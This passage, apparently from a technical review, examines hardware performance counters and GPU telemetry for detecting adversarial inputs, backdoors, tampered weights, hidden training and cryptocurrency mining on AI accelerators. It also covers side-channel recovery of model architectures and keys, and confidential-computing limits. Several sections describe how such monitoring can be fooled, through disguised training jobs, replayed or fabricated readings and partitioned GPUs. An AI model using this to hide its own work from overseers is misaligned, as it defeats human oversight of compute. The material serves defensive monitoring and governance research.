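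A change that recurs in every step is easier to find. If the same layer always runs 10% longer, it adds 0.125% to the total time, however long the window is. If readings normally vary by 1% from one window to the next, a single reading can't reveal that change. But the average of 600 readings, which take a minute to collect, has an uncertainty of only about 0.04% if the variations are random and independent. On a real service, the number of users can change by far more than 0.125% within a minute, so the monitor would have to compare time per step under the same load. This method might detect an altered kernel, but it would not detect an adversarial photograph that passes through the model once.

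Servers also process many requests together. If a batch contains 64 photographs and one is adversarial, the other 63 contribute most of the activations and dilute any effect it has on the batch's totals.

Power readings have the same weakness at shorter timescales. *FinGraV* (2024) measured matrix multiplications on a GPU that reports power as an average over one millisecond. The error was about 20% for a multiplication that lasted longer than a millisecond and 80% for a much shorter one.

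Kernel-level tools avoid the averaging. In the example, a CUPTI activity record would show the slow layer taking 0.275 milliseconds instead of 0.25. So this part of the claim is true of the readings operators usually collect, but not of every reading the hardware can provide.

### Zeros that the hardware skips

Any number times zero is zero, so a chip can save time by skipping such multiplications. It then does less work and finishes sooner on inputs that produce more zeros. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes neural networks for small processors in which the processor neither fetches nor multiplies the matching weights when an input value is zero. The timing differences revealed which pixels of a handwritten digit were blank, but the method doesn't work for general images, which have few exact zeros.

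It is less clear whether large accelerators skip zeros during ordinary matrix multiplication. *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's running time varied with the sparsity of its activations, both on Intel processors and on an A100. The paper attributes this to skipped zeros, and reports that the effect remained when the clock frequency was locked. Gregersen and colleagues saw no comparable difference in time on the same type of GPU, even with sparse matrices. The two groups used different programs, which may explain the difference in their results. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public interfaces for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs do not specify that zeros may be skipped. Anyone planning to rely on this signal would need to test it on their own hardware and software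 first.

The evidence is more direct for AMX, a matrix unit built into recent Intel server processors. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that AMX multiplies faster when more of the values are zero, even with the processor's frequency fixed. The difference was significant mainly when the unit had been idle between multiplications, so a server that keeps it busy would probably show little difference.

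### Power and clock speed

The data a chip processes can greatly affect its power use. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports power differences of up to 67% when an A100 ran the same multiplication program on matrices of the same size but different contents. Gregersen and colleagues found differences of up to 38%. In their tests, power was lower when the values had similar bits or the matrices contained more zeros, and sorting the values often reduced it too.

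These differences can also affect speed. A GPU that reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed, so values that take more power to process can make the same work take longer. In a blog post, Ujeniya describes a multiplication that ran more slowly on random data than on constant data because the average clock speed was lower.

Tao and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. They were comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs, and one seemed to make the matrix multiplications faster. They then discovered that one of the two tests was using memory that had not been filled with proper weights. To follow this up, they timed multiplications on a B300, a newer NVIDIA GPU, and changed only the weight values. A grouped multiplication, which handles several matrices in one kernel, took 31.1 milliseconds with random weights and 18.9 with zeros, or 39% less. An ordinary multiplication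 took 21% less time with zeros. They ran this experiment once, with five timed repetitions per case, and recorded neither power nor clock speed, so the cause is still unknown. In a separate stress test, the power limit lowered the clock from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput also fell.

If a slower clock is responsible, the multiplication takes about the same number of cycles but more milliseconds, so a monitor could detect the change by comparing elapsed times but not by comparing cycle counts.

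None of these tests resembles an attack on a model. A matrix of zeros differs greatly from a matrix of random numbers, whereas an adversarial photograph differs only slightly from the original. Gregersen and colleagues also repeated each multiplication at least 10,000 times while reading the power every 100 milliseconds, but a model processes a user's photograph once. When they moved to another virtual machine, their readings occasionally shifted by up to 10 watts on a GPU with a 300-watt limit. They attributed this to manufacturing differences between chips, and a monitor would have to distinguish an attack's effect on power from that variation. *AdvScan* (2026) nevertheless proposes power analysis to detect adversarial inputs.

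### Branches and memory look-ups

The counts depend more on a model's data when the model runs on an ordinary processor. Suppose the program computes ReLU with a branch that writes zero if a value is negative and otherwise keeps it. When nearly all the values are positive, the processor predicts the branch correctly almost every time. When positive and negative values are equally common and randomly ordered, it predicts wrongly about half the time, so a layer with a million activations could add about 500,000 branch misses. An adversarial input that changes the mix of signs would change this count. The effect disappears if the program instead uses a single instruction, with no branch, to take the larger of the value and zero.

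Cache misses depend on which addresses a program reads. In most matrix multiplications the addresses depend only on the sizes of the matrices, but in some other steps they depend on the input. A language model starts by fetching a stored row of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The rows for common tokens are more likely to be in the cache already, so a prompt full of rare words can cause more misses. These look-ups are a tiny part of the model's work, so an operator who reads only totals for the GPU is unlikely to notice the extra misses.

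Work on the host can vary with the input even when the GPU's doesn't. Decompressing a detailed photograph usually takes longer than decompressing a plain one of the same size. Noise added to an image might therefore change the host's counts, but so would the natural detail in a photograph of gravel.

### Routing among experts

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer with 128 experts that uses four for each token. The router's choice depends on the token and its context, so in these models the content of a prompt changes what the hardware does.

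The total number of expert assignments is the same for harmful and harmless prompts of the same length. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of assignments in a layer as T × K, where T is the number of tokens in the prompt and K is the number of experts per token. With four experts per token, a 500-token prompt produces 2,000 assignments in each layer, whether it asks for a recipe or for malicious software. The distribution of those assignments differs, as one prompt might send 60 tokens to a particular expert and another only five.

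Lv and colleagues used this distribution to look for harmful prompts without reading them. With NVIDIA's Nsight profiler, they recorded how many GPU threads each expert used while the model processed the prompt. In a check on one model, the thread count rose in proportion to the number of tokens sent to the expert. They trained a simple classifier on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on a collection left out of training, using four open models and two types of GPU.

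The classifier's score measures how well it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. A score of 1 means that every harmful prompt ranked above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. The lowest score was 0.92. With a fixed threshold, the classifier labelled between 85% and 98% of the prompts correctly. The harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous words replaced, so the classifier wasn't just reacting to length or sentence structure. But these harmless prompts aren't typical of what people ask a chatbot, so the results don't give the false alarm rate on a real service.

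This is the clearest exception to the claim that general readings miss AI-specific anomalies, though it depends on detailed readings. The thread counts come from launch records, not performance counters, because Lv and colleagues calculated them from the size of each kernel launch. DCGM's averages would not contain these counts, and they may also be unavailable on other software. For example, Tao and colleagues' training system computes many experts in one grouped kernel, which probably removes the separate thread count for each expert. On a server that processes many prompts at once, the counts would combine tokens from different users.

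Attackers can use the same readings to target the privacy of users' prompts. *MoEcho* (2025) used GPU performance counters to obtain the load on each expert as part of such an attack.

### The length of prompts and answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the layers. At 20 milliseconds per pass, a 30-token refusal takes 0.6 seconds and a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds. Nearly every count for the request grows with the number of passes. If an attack causes a model to give a long answer to something it would normally refuse, the counts will be many times higher than for a refusal.

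The prompt's length also affects the counts, because it sets the size of the matrices. Jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, are often longer than direct questions because they surround the request with role-play or complicated instructions. But many ordinary users paste in long documents and want long answers, so length is weak evidence of bad intent. A company that runs the model can also read the exact token counts from its own logs, so performance counters add information about length only for an outside party without access to those logs.

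### Threats and the readings that could show them

The analysis of each threat in the following table starts with what the threat changes physically. The third column lists readings that this change could affect, although the effect may be too small to use. The last column lists harmless causes that could produce the same readings.

| Threat | What changes physically | Reading that could show it | Innocent cause that looks the same |
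|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Input values and activations; the number of operations usually stays the same | Power or time where they depend on values; branch and cache misses on a processor | An unusual photograph; a warmer room; a different chip |
| Backdoor trigger | Activations and output for inputs that contain the trigger | As for an adversarial input; length of the answer, if the backdoor affects it | A rare subject; a request for a long answer |
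| Changed weights | Stored values and, as a result, activations; matrix sizes stay the same | Memory error counts, if the check bits catch the change; link traffic, if someone loads a new copy | A failing memory chip; a routine model update |
| Memory hammering | Very frequent access to the same memory rows | Memory traffic, cache misses, corrected memory errors | A program that uses memory heavily; a failing memory chip |
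| Skipped kernel | The work of one layer or part of a layer is missing | List of kernels, instructions per step, time per step | A software update that fuses two kernels |
| Model-stealing queries | More requests, each processed normally | Activity and traffic over hours or days | A customer running a large batch of documents |
| Harmful prompts | Token values, often length, and the choice of experts | Threads per expert; total time per request | A harmless question about the same subject; a long document |
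| Unauthorised training | Extra calculations to adjust the weights, more data in memory, regular exchanges between GPUs | Memory in use, tensor activity, NVLink traffic | Authorised training; a large model spread over several GPUs |

Backdoors are harder to prepare for than adversarial inputs, even though both act through the activations. A defender can generate adversarial photographs and record how they change the readings, but usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger and so has no examples to test.

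Memory hammering and changed weights can be two stages of the same attack, and the hammering is easier to detect. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which flipping about 20 bits took no more than 100 seconds, and another in which 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network to guessing. A monitor that takes one reading per second might take as many as 100 readings while the memory traffic is unusual. After that, the model runs with damaged weights, but its operation counts are normal. An accelerator that only serves a model doesn't update the weights, so the damage lasts until someone reloads them. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes watching the activations of each layer for signs of flipped bits. An operator could also test for the damage directly by comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy.

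Skipping a kernel removes work but may barely change the usual utilisation figures. If one of the 80 layers in the earlier example is missing, a step takes 19.75 milliseconds instead of 20. A busy server starts the next step sooner, so the GPU remains fully occupied and tensor activity stays about the same. The omission is obvious in a list of the kernels that ran. Almusaddar and colleagues could tell from detailed GPU traces that the second layer of a small image model had not run.

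Hardware counters are the wrong place to look for model-stealing queries. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack as repeated querying until the attacker has enough information to clone the model. Each query can be ordinary, and the counters show only that the service is busy. The request log shows who sent the queries and what they contained.

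Unauthorised training leaves much larger traces. Besides the weights, training has to store gradients (the direction in which to adjust each weight) and the optimizer's running averages, which control the size of the adjustments. In a typical arrangement, a model's working weights take 2 bytes each, and training adds a more precise copy of each weight, its gradient and two running averages, at 4 bytes apiece. At 18 bytes per weight instead of 2, a model with 7 billion weights needs 126 GB for training and 14 GB for serving, not counting activations. Memory use alone can still mislead, because software for serving language models often reserves most of the free memory for ongoing conversations. Traffic between GPUs is a second clue. In Tao and colleagues' system, the GPUs combine their gradients once per training step, which should produce bursts at regular intervals. GPUs that share a large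 model also exchange data constantly while answering requests, but they do so within each layer or group of layers and have no gradients to combine.

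## Identifying the model or job that is running, and who may read the counters

Unauthorised training is easier to spot than an adversarial photograph because it changes the kind and amount of work a chip does, which counters record well. Counters can often show whether a GPU is training a model or serving one, and sometimes which layers the model has. An operator can use this information to look for misuse, but it can also help someone copy the model, so chip makers have restricted who may read the counters.

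### Recovering a model's layers

Different types of layer need different ratios of arithmetic to memory traffic. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs uses each of its 16.8 million weights once per input. At 2 bytes per weight, the chip reads 34 MB of weights to perform 16.8 million multiplications. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. One with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 filter has only 36,864 weights, or 74 KB, but performs 116 million multiplications on a 56 × 56 image. It does about seven times as much arithmetic as the fully connected layer while reading less than a four-hundredth as much weight data. An observer who can see instruction counts and memory traffic should easily tell the two apart.

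In *Inferring DNN layer-types through a Hardware Performance Counters based Side Channel Attack*, Kumar, Teja R and Panda (2021) recorded cache accesses, cache misses, branches and total instructions while a neural network ran on an ordinary processor, and trained a classifier to identify each layer's type from these counts. It was right more than 90% of the time without any prior knowledge of the network's design. Some layer types are much more common than others, so a classifier can score well by always guessing the common ones, and the researchers corrected for this. A list of layer types lacks the weights needed to copy the model, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it helps an attacker prepare adversarial inputs.

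On GPUs, the order in which kernels run also helps identify the model. *DeepSniffer* (2020) learns to recognise each type of layer from measurements such as the volume of memory reads and writes. It also learns which layers tend to follow each other, because designers reuse the same arrangements. If a kernel could belong to either of two types of layer, the layers around it often indicate which one is right.

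Fusing several steps into one kernel makes this harder because it removes the boundaries between layers. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* studies models that a compiler has fused this way. Its method predicts which operations each part of a GPU trace contains, then works out the sequence of layers from them. It outperformed earlier methods, so a company can't rely on fusion to hide its model's design.

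Totals alone can be enough to recognise a model. *InferNet* (2023) uses a summary of kernel calls, memory events and system-level readings, without a detailed record of how they changed over time. Using only part of that summary, it identified the architecture correctly in every test on two types of NVIDIA GPU. But it works by fingerprinting, which presumably requires the attacker to have already profiled the design, so the perfect score is little evidence that it could identify a new, private one.

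Encrypting the memory doesn't hide these patterns. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) shows that the rate at which a chip fetches weights can reveal the model's architecture even if both the data and the memory addresses are encrypted. Fetching 34 MB of weights produces 34 MB of traffic whether or not they are encrypted. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), attackers also use the time a layer takes to rule out layer sizes that would need more or fewer multiplications.

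A defender can use the same methods to check that a server is still running the approved model. This would probably detect a replacement model of a different design, but it would not detect a fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the layers, so the counts stay nearly the same.

### Telling training from other jobs

For many purposes an operator only needs to know the type of job. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine status values from NVIDIA's management library to try to tell only whether a GPU was training a model. The values are GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They took one reading a second, which had no measurable effect on the jobs.

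They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to NVIDIA's B200.

| Class | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | Image classifiers; language models with up to 70 billion weights; 421 runs disguised as something else |
| Inference (using a trained model) | 352 | Chatbots, image generation, speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

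The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each one, for example by its average power and by how regularly the readings rose and fell. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. To keep the test fair, they put all the windows from each run into either the training data or the test data. The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

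Each training step runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), calculates how to adjust the weights (the backward pass) and then updates them, which gives training a recognisable rhythm. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens uses roughly three times as much energy as running only the forward pass on them. A monitor can measure the energy but not the number of tokens, so it can't apply this ratio directly and has to rely on the level of the readings and how they vary.

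A 3% false alarm rate is a problem when misuse is rare. Suppose 990 of an operator's 1,000 GPUs are serving models and 10 are secretly training. In one window, the classifier would flag about 10 training GPUs and 30 others, so three quarters of the alarms would be false. Checking more windows helps if the errors are random, but an unusual legitimate job may look like training for as long as it runs.

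Rahman and Tajdari's classifier transferred well to new hardware when trained on a variety of GPUs. Accuracy on undisguised jobs was at least 99.8% on a GPU model left out of the training data, but a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-center GPUs. When one ordinary workload was left out instead, average accuracy on that workload was slightly lower, at 97.6%. The detection rate fell as low as 43% when training jobs were disguised by a method absent from the classifier's training data.

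Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues that used performance counters to find hidden cryptocurrency miners. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded several kinds of job on an L40S, another NVIDIA data-center GPU, ten times a second. Its mining program could be identified by a mismatch between the reported utilisation and the clock speed, which stayed fixed. Training and a memory-hammering program both showed 100% utilisation, so that measure alone could not distinguish them, but training drew 349 watts while the hammering program drew only 237 because it spent its time waiting for memory.

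These differences may be smaller in practice. The experiment used continuous matrix multiplication in place of training and a stand-in for real mining software, and each program ran alone on the GPU.

More detailed counters can distinguish types of inference, but collecting them makes jobs run much more slowly. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a 2026 system that used 24 counters per kernel to tell families of inference workload apart with 87–93% accuracy. Collecting the counters with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

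### When the operator is the suspect

A cloud company can generally trust its own monitoring software when it checks its customers, but a regulator checking the company can't, because the company controls the software that reads the GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the company could invent readings, or replay old ones from a permitted job while a hidden job runs. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the false readings would look normal.

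One study clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 GPU and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because the GPU mostly waits for memory during it, so the current drops briefly and then rises when the next step begins. NVIDIA's own telemetry updates only tens of times a second and can smooth out a short drop. But all the recordings come from a single GPU, and a regulator would need physical access to every GPU it wanted to check.

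### Mixed jobs and unknown jobs

Classifiers do best when one job fills the whole window. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's main collection contained at least one complete weight update. If a large model takes 20 seconds per step, most five-second windows contain no update, and a monitor would need longer recordings.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses jobs that take turns on a GPU. Its detector is trained only on permitted work that the operator has declared, and it flags anything that departs from that work. It can therefore flag training mixed in with permitted inference without anyone having to collect examples of every prohibited job. However, a legitimate job may also trigger an alarm if the operator forgot to declare it. The study's detection rates exclude windows that contain only part of a training step, so they don't apply to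 very short bursts of training.

When two jobs run side by side on a GPU, whole-GPU readings such as power combine their effects. Partitioning the GPU separates some readings but makes others unavailable. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that virtualisation, which lets several customers share hardware as if each had their own, hides low-level telemetry. An operator may then be unable to tell which customer used the computing power, or to notice that someone has switched to a different kind of work.

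The type of job also doesn't show whether the job is allowed. An operator has reason to ask questions if a GPU rented only to serve a model appears to be training one, but not if the contract allows fine-tuning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists harder versions of the question, such as whether a training run exceeds a legal limit on computing power or whether a model is assisting a cyberattack. A customer can also divide a large run among several accounts or providers, so no single operator sees all of it.

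*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the line between training and inference may become less clear. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model writes many answers and then learns from their scores, so much of the training run is ordinary inference, with weight updates in between.

### How counters leak secrets

In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside showed that an ordinary program could spy on other programs that shared its NVIDIA GPU. They used memory usage and performance counter readings to work out which websites a user was visiting and how many neurons a layer of someone else's neural network had. In 2019, NVIDIA changed its drivers so that by default only administrators can use the performance counters. By default, Linux also stops unprivileged users from reading a processor's counters.

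These restrictions don't protect a customer from the administrator, but confidential computing is meant to. AMD's server processors can run confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory encrypted so that the cloud operator can't read it. The operator still controls the host, the hardware and software that run the virtual machine. *CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) examined 335 counter events on these processors and found that the host could observe 228 of them while a confidential virtual machine was running. The host could read the counters after almost every instruction by interrupting the virtual machine very frequently.

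AMD had declared this kind of monitoring out of scope, arguing that a customer's data is usually secret but the code is not. But many programs behave differently depending on the data. If a program takes a branch when a secret bit is 1 and not when it is 0, the branch count reveals the bit. Gast and colleagues used such counts to recover a 4,096-bit private key, the kind servers use to prove their identity, while the program made a single signature. The attack took less than eight minutes and worked on all ten test keys. They also recovered six-digit one-time passwords in an average of 31 guesses, compared with about 500,000 for blind guessing.

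A neural network's weights are safer from this attack than a cryptographic key, because matrix multiplication rarely branches on its data. But companies often encrypt valuable weights, and ordinary code handles the decryption key. AMD confirmed the findings in May 2024 and planned a feature that gives each virtual machine its own set of counters, hidden from the host. Intel's equivalent technology already hides the counters from the host.

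### What an operator can still read

NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the same protection to GPUs, starting with the H100. It needs a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. There are three modes. In CC-Off, the GPU works as usual. In CC-On, all the protections are active and the hardware disables every performance counter. CC-DevTools restores the counters so that developers can find out why a program is slow.

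CC-On blocks the customer as well as the operator from reading the counters. A company that wants to check its own kernels for tampering by comparing their counts with reference traces, as ShadowScope does, would have to choose between that check and hiding its work from the operator.

NVIDIA's documents differ on how much protection CC-DevTools leaves in place. The introduction to confidential computing on the H100 describes the security protections as disabled, while Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that data is still encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPU. By both accounts the counters are available, so the mode is unsuitable for secret work.

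An operator can't switch a customer to CC-DevTools unnoticed, provided the customer checks. A change of mode takes effect only after the GPU resets. Before using the GPU, the customer's software can request an attestation report, a signed statement of the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, which shows whether CC-DevTools is on. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe how the software verifies it:

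1. It checks that the GPU's certificate traces back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it.
2. It checks the signature on the report.
3. It compares the measurements in the report with the correct values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

The software can refuse to send any data if one of these checks fails.

Gu and colleagues also tested how much of an H100 the host can still see. They read the GPU's entire register space, about 4.2 million locations, once in normal mode and once in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and only 1,042 locations, or 0.02%, still returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1,042 readable ones reveal anything useful. Gu and colleagues also found a small leak in messages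 between the driver and the GPU. The contents are encrypted but the headers are not, and the host can sometimes work out the type of command from a header.

Servers usually have another route to the GPU through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to manage machines remotely. It can normally read temperatures and even performance counters. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the controller gets only anonymous information about the health of the card. They don't list the readings this includes. Temperature is probably one, but an operator who depends on power or utilisation readings would need to test whether they are still available.

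The white paper describes the same rules for Blackwell as for Hopper, so moving to the newer chips doesn't restore access to the counters. Blackwell also encrypts the NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted. The paper doesn't cover later chips, so an operator would need to check the documentation for each new generation.

| Arrangement | What the operator can read |
|---|---|
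| Operator's own GPU, administrator account | Status values and performance counters |
| Operator's own GPU, ordinary account | Status values; performance counters only if an administrator allows it |
| GPU divided into partitions | DCGM metrics for each partition; some readings only for the whole GPU |
| Whole GPU assigned to a customer's virtual machine | Readings from the management controller; the NVIDIA driver runs inside the customer's machine, out of the operator's reach |
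| CC-On | Anonymous card health |
| CC-DevTools | Customer's developers can use the counters; the operator should not expect normal access |

Power draw is harder to hide than counter readings. An operator can measure the current going into a server even when the GPU is in confidential mode, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that this mode does not cover. A probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used should therefore still give some idea of the type of job running.

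### Keeping some of the information

Disabling the counters protects customers, but it also helps a malicious customer avoid detection. One alternative is to collect only combined counts. *Penrose* (2025) samples which kernels run on GPUs and how long they take, reduces the samples to histograms, and encrypts these so that a server can add them together without decrypting them. One small cloud server can handle 100,000 GPUs and, if each is active 10% of the time, cover 99% of the applications within a day. A chip maker can use the totals to learn what customers run, but someone looking for one misused GPU can't separate its activity from the rest.

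Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues (2025), in *TEEcorrelate*, propose a way for a host to keep watching an individual confidential virtual machine. The group includes several of the researchers behind CounterSEVeillance. Their design makes the counters slower and less exact, so that large changes remain visible and small ones disappear. With the recommended settings, it works as follows:

1. The processor counts events privately until the virtual machine has completed a million instructions. The host sees no change before then.
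2. The processor generates a 64-bit random number and counts the ones in it. This count, B, is usually close to 32.
3. It picks a second random number, R, between 0 and 31.
4. It adds an offset of 32B + R − 1,024 to the true count and reports the result. If this is lower than the last reported value, it repeats that value, so the counter never runs backwards.

The offset is usually no more than a few hundred in either direction, and values near the limit of 1,024 are extremely rare. If a virtual machine suddenly causes 40,000 cache misses, the host might see 39,900 or 40,150 and would recognise the surge either way. But a secret bit that adds a single branch to the count has almost no effect on the reported value.

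An attacker could try to remove the noise by repeating the measurement. If the true count is one higher, the chance that the reported value goes up changes by at most 0.0031. For a chance near one half, the number of measurements needed to notice such a difference is roughly

n ≈ (1.28 / 0.0031)² ≈ 170,000

where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 90% confidence. Weissteiner and colleagues' exact calculation gives 166,077, and even then the attacker would be wrong 19% of the time. Doubling the range of the noise quadruples the number of measurements.

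They calculated what this would do to the attacks from CounterSEVeillance, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the virtual machine except the secret.

| Target of the attack | Time without the defence | Time with it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time password | 18 seconds | 34.7 days |
| Key that generates the passwords | 0.58 seconds | 285.4 days |
| RSA private key | 7.15 minutes | 824.6 days |
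| HQC, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers | 6.13 minutes | 27.0 days |

A one-time password expires after 30 seconds, so an attack that takes a month is useless against it. The private key is in principle more vulnerable because it may stay in use for years, but the attacker would have to keep interrupting the victim's machine for more than two years without anyone noticing.

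The host could still read the counters hundreds of times per second, which is more than enough for some existing detectors. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, checks its counters every 50 milliseconds for signs of Spectre, an attack that exploits the processor's guesses about branches. Weissteiner and colleagues estimate that their design would slow a virtual machine by less than 0.09%. They calculated this from known instruction times, because the design requires changes to the processor that nobody has made. The design also doesn't protect counters that several processor cores share, such as those for the last-level cache.

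Weissteiner and colleagues designed this defense for CPUs, and it would do much less to hide a neural network on a GPU. They acknowledge that it offers no protection when a secret changes a count by thousands. The fully connected and convolutional layers described earlier differ by about 100 million multiplications, so an error of 1,024 would not disguise either. Noise large enough to hide a model's layers would probably also hide much of what an operator needs to tell training from inference.

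## Building a baseline and testing a detector

An operator who can read suitable counters still has to decide which values are abnormal. The usual method is to record normal runs as a baseline and raise an alarm when a later reading differs from the baseline by more than a set threshold. Researchers have used this method longest on ordinary processors. *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* (2013) reported that performance counters could identify malware, and that a detector built from a few variants of a malicious program could recognise many other variants. Foreman was similarly optimistic in 2018. Other researchers then re-examined this kind of work and found that many of the good results depended on how the tests were set up.

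### Stating the threat

Suppose an operator runs one language model on a group of GPUs and wants to know whether someone is also mining cryptocurrency on them. A useful description of this threat covers what the attacker can do, which parts of the chip the attack uses, how long it lasts and what the monitor can read. Mining relies on the ordinary arithmetic units and earns little unless it runs for hours, so the operator can watch those units and the power draw, and one reading per second is fast enough. If the goal is only to "detect misuse", the operator can't tell which readings are relevant or which attacks to test.

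Some threats turn out at this stage to be unsuitable for detection with counters. *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a user's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. A user who encrypts the same files for privacy makes the processor do the same kind of work. The two cases differ in who holds the key, which counters don't record.

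### Choosing events and checking the counts

Each event a detector uses should have a known reason to change during the attack, and all the events should fit on the counters at once, since time-sharing adds errors. Zhou and colleagues had an AMD processor with 130 usable events and six counters. They measured all 130 events on seven ordinary office programs and kept the six that they could summarise most accurately with two numbers each. They didn't compare harmful programs with harmless ones when choosing. One of the six events was how often a program ran the instruction that identifies the processor, and the researchers saw no reason why that should relate to malware. They concluded from their experiments that counters can't distinguish malware from harmless software, but a better choice of events might have given better results.

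An event is clearly unsuitable if its readings during attacks overlap almost completely with its normal readings. An event that separates the two perfectly for no known reason is also suspect, because it may reflect a difference in recording method.

The operator should also check the counters on a program whose correct counts are known. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test, using small hand-written programs on three generations of Intel processor. One program used a repeat instruction to read from memory a million times. Two software tools that follow a program instruction by instruction counted 1,000,007 instructions and no branches, but the hardware counters showed 254 instructions and 247 branches. When the same task was written as an ordinary loop, the hardware instruction count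 was off by only 246 in two million, or about 0.01%.

The surplus in the loop matched the number of page faults, which occur when a program uses memory that the operating system hasn't yet prepared for it. Hardware interrupts and other programs can also affect the counts, so two runs with identical inputs may give different counts. Das and colleagues warn that a 1–5% variation can be enough to make a security detector perform poorly. Of the 41 security papers they examined, only four acknowledged that counts vary between runs, and none corrected for it.

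Counts can also include another program's events. A processor core switches between programs many times a second and its counters keep running, so the monitor has to save and restore the counts at every switch. Many published detectors didn't do this. Das and colleagues tested how much it matters, using 313 malware samples and five ordinary applications. For separating malware from harmless programs, saving and restoring the counts raised the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, only from 87% to 89%. For telling 14 malware families and a web browser apart, it raised the score by about 8 percentage points, and by 32 for one family. One malware sample had been switched out 11,735 times in a minute, which left about 15% of its data incomplete or mixed with other programs' events.

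These error sizes are for Intel processors, but the same check works on a GPU. An operator can run a matrix multiplication of known size a hundred times and see how much the instruction count and tensor activity vary.

### Recording normal runs

The baseline should cover the conditions in which the detector will run. For a language model, these include short and long prompts, different batch sizes, cold and hot GPUs, and every software version in service. For example, four prompt lengths, five batch sizes, three temperatures and two software versions make 120 combinations. Thirty one-minute runs of each would take 60 hours on one GPU, and the operator should repeat at least some of them on other GPUs because chips differ.

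A baseline that leaves out a condition produces alarms whenever that condition occurs. The operator can find the gap by plotting alarms against load, temperature, GPU and software version. If most alarms come from the busiest hour, the baseline probably lacks large batches. An attack that was already under way during the recording is harder to notice, because the detector will treat it as normal. Recording on freshly installed machines with trusted software reduces this risk.

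Baseline recordings should come from the same kind of system that the detector will monitor. Zhou and colleagues ran two standard test programs on a processor, first directly and then inside a virtual machine. Most of the counts from the two settings were only weakly correlated. A baseline from a test machine may therefore help little on a virtualised server.

Normal and attack recordings also need to differ only in the attack. Zhou and colleagues gave their harmless programs an internet connection and used a tool that sent random clicks and keystrokes to any program with a window. The malware received no clicks, and they cut it off from the internet for safety. They argue that the network difference didn't matter because both kinds of program worked properly, but a classifier could have learned to recognise the clicks or the network activity, which would have made detection look easier than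 it was.

### Fitting a model

The simplest model stores the average of each reading and how much it normally varies. Suppose that at a batch size of 16, the ordinary arithmetic units are active 8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Mining that adds 5 points would raise the reading to five standard deviations above average, which is easy to see. If the operator combines all batch sizes into one average, the standard deviation might be 4 points, and the same mining would raise the reading by only 1.25 standard deviations. The model should therefore account for batch size, which the operator can get from the server's logs.

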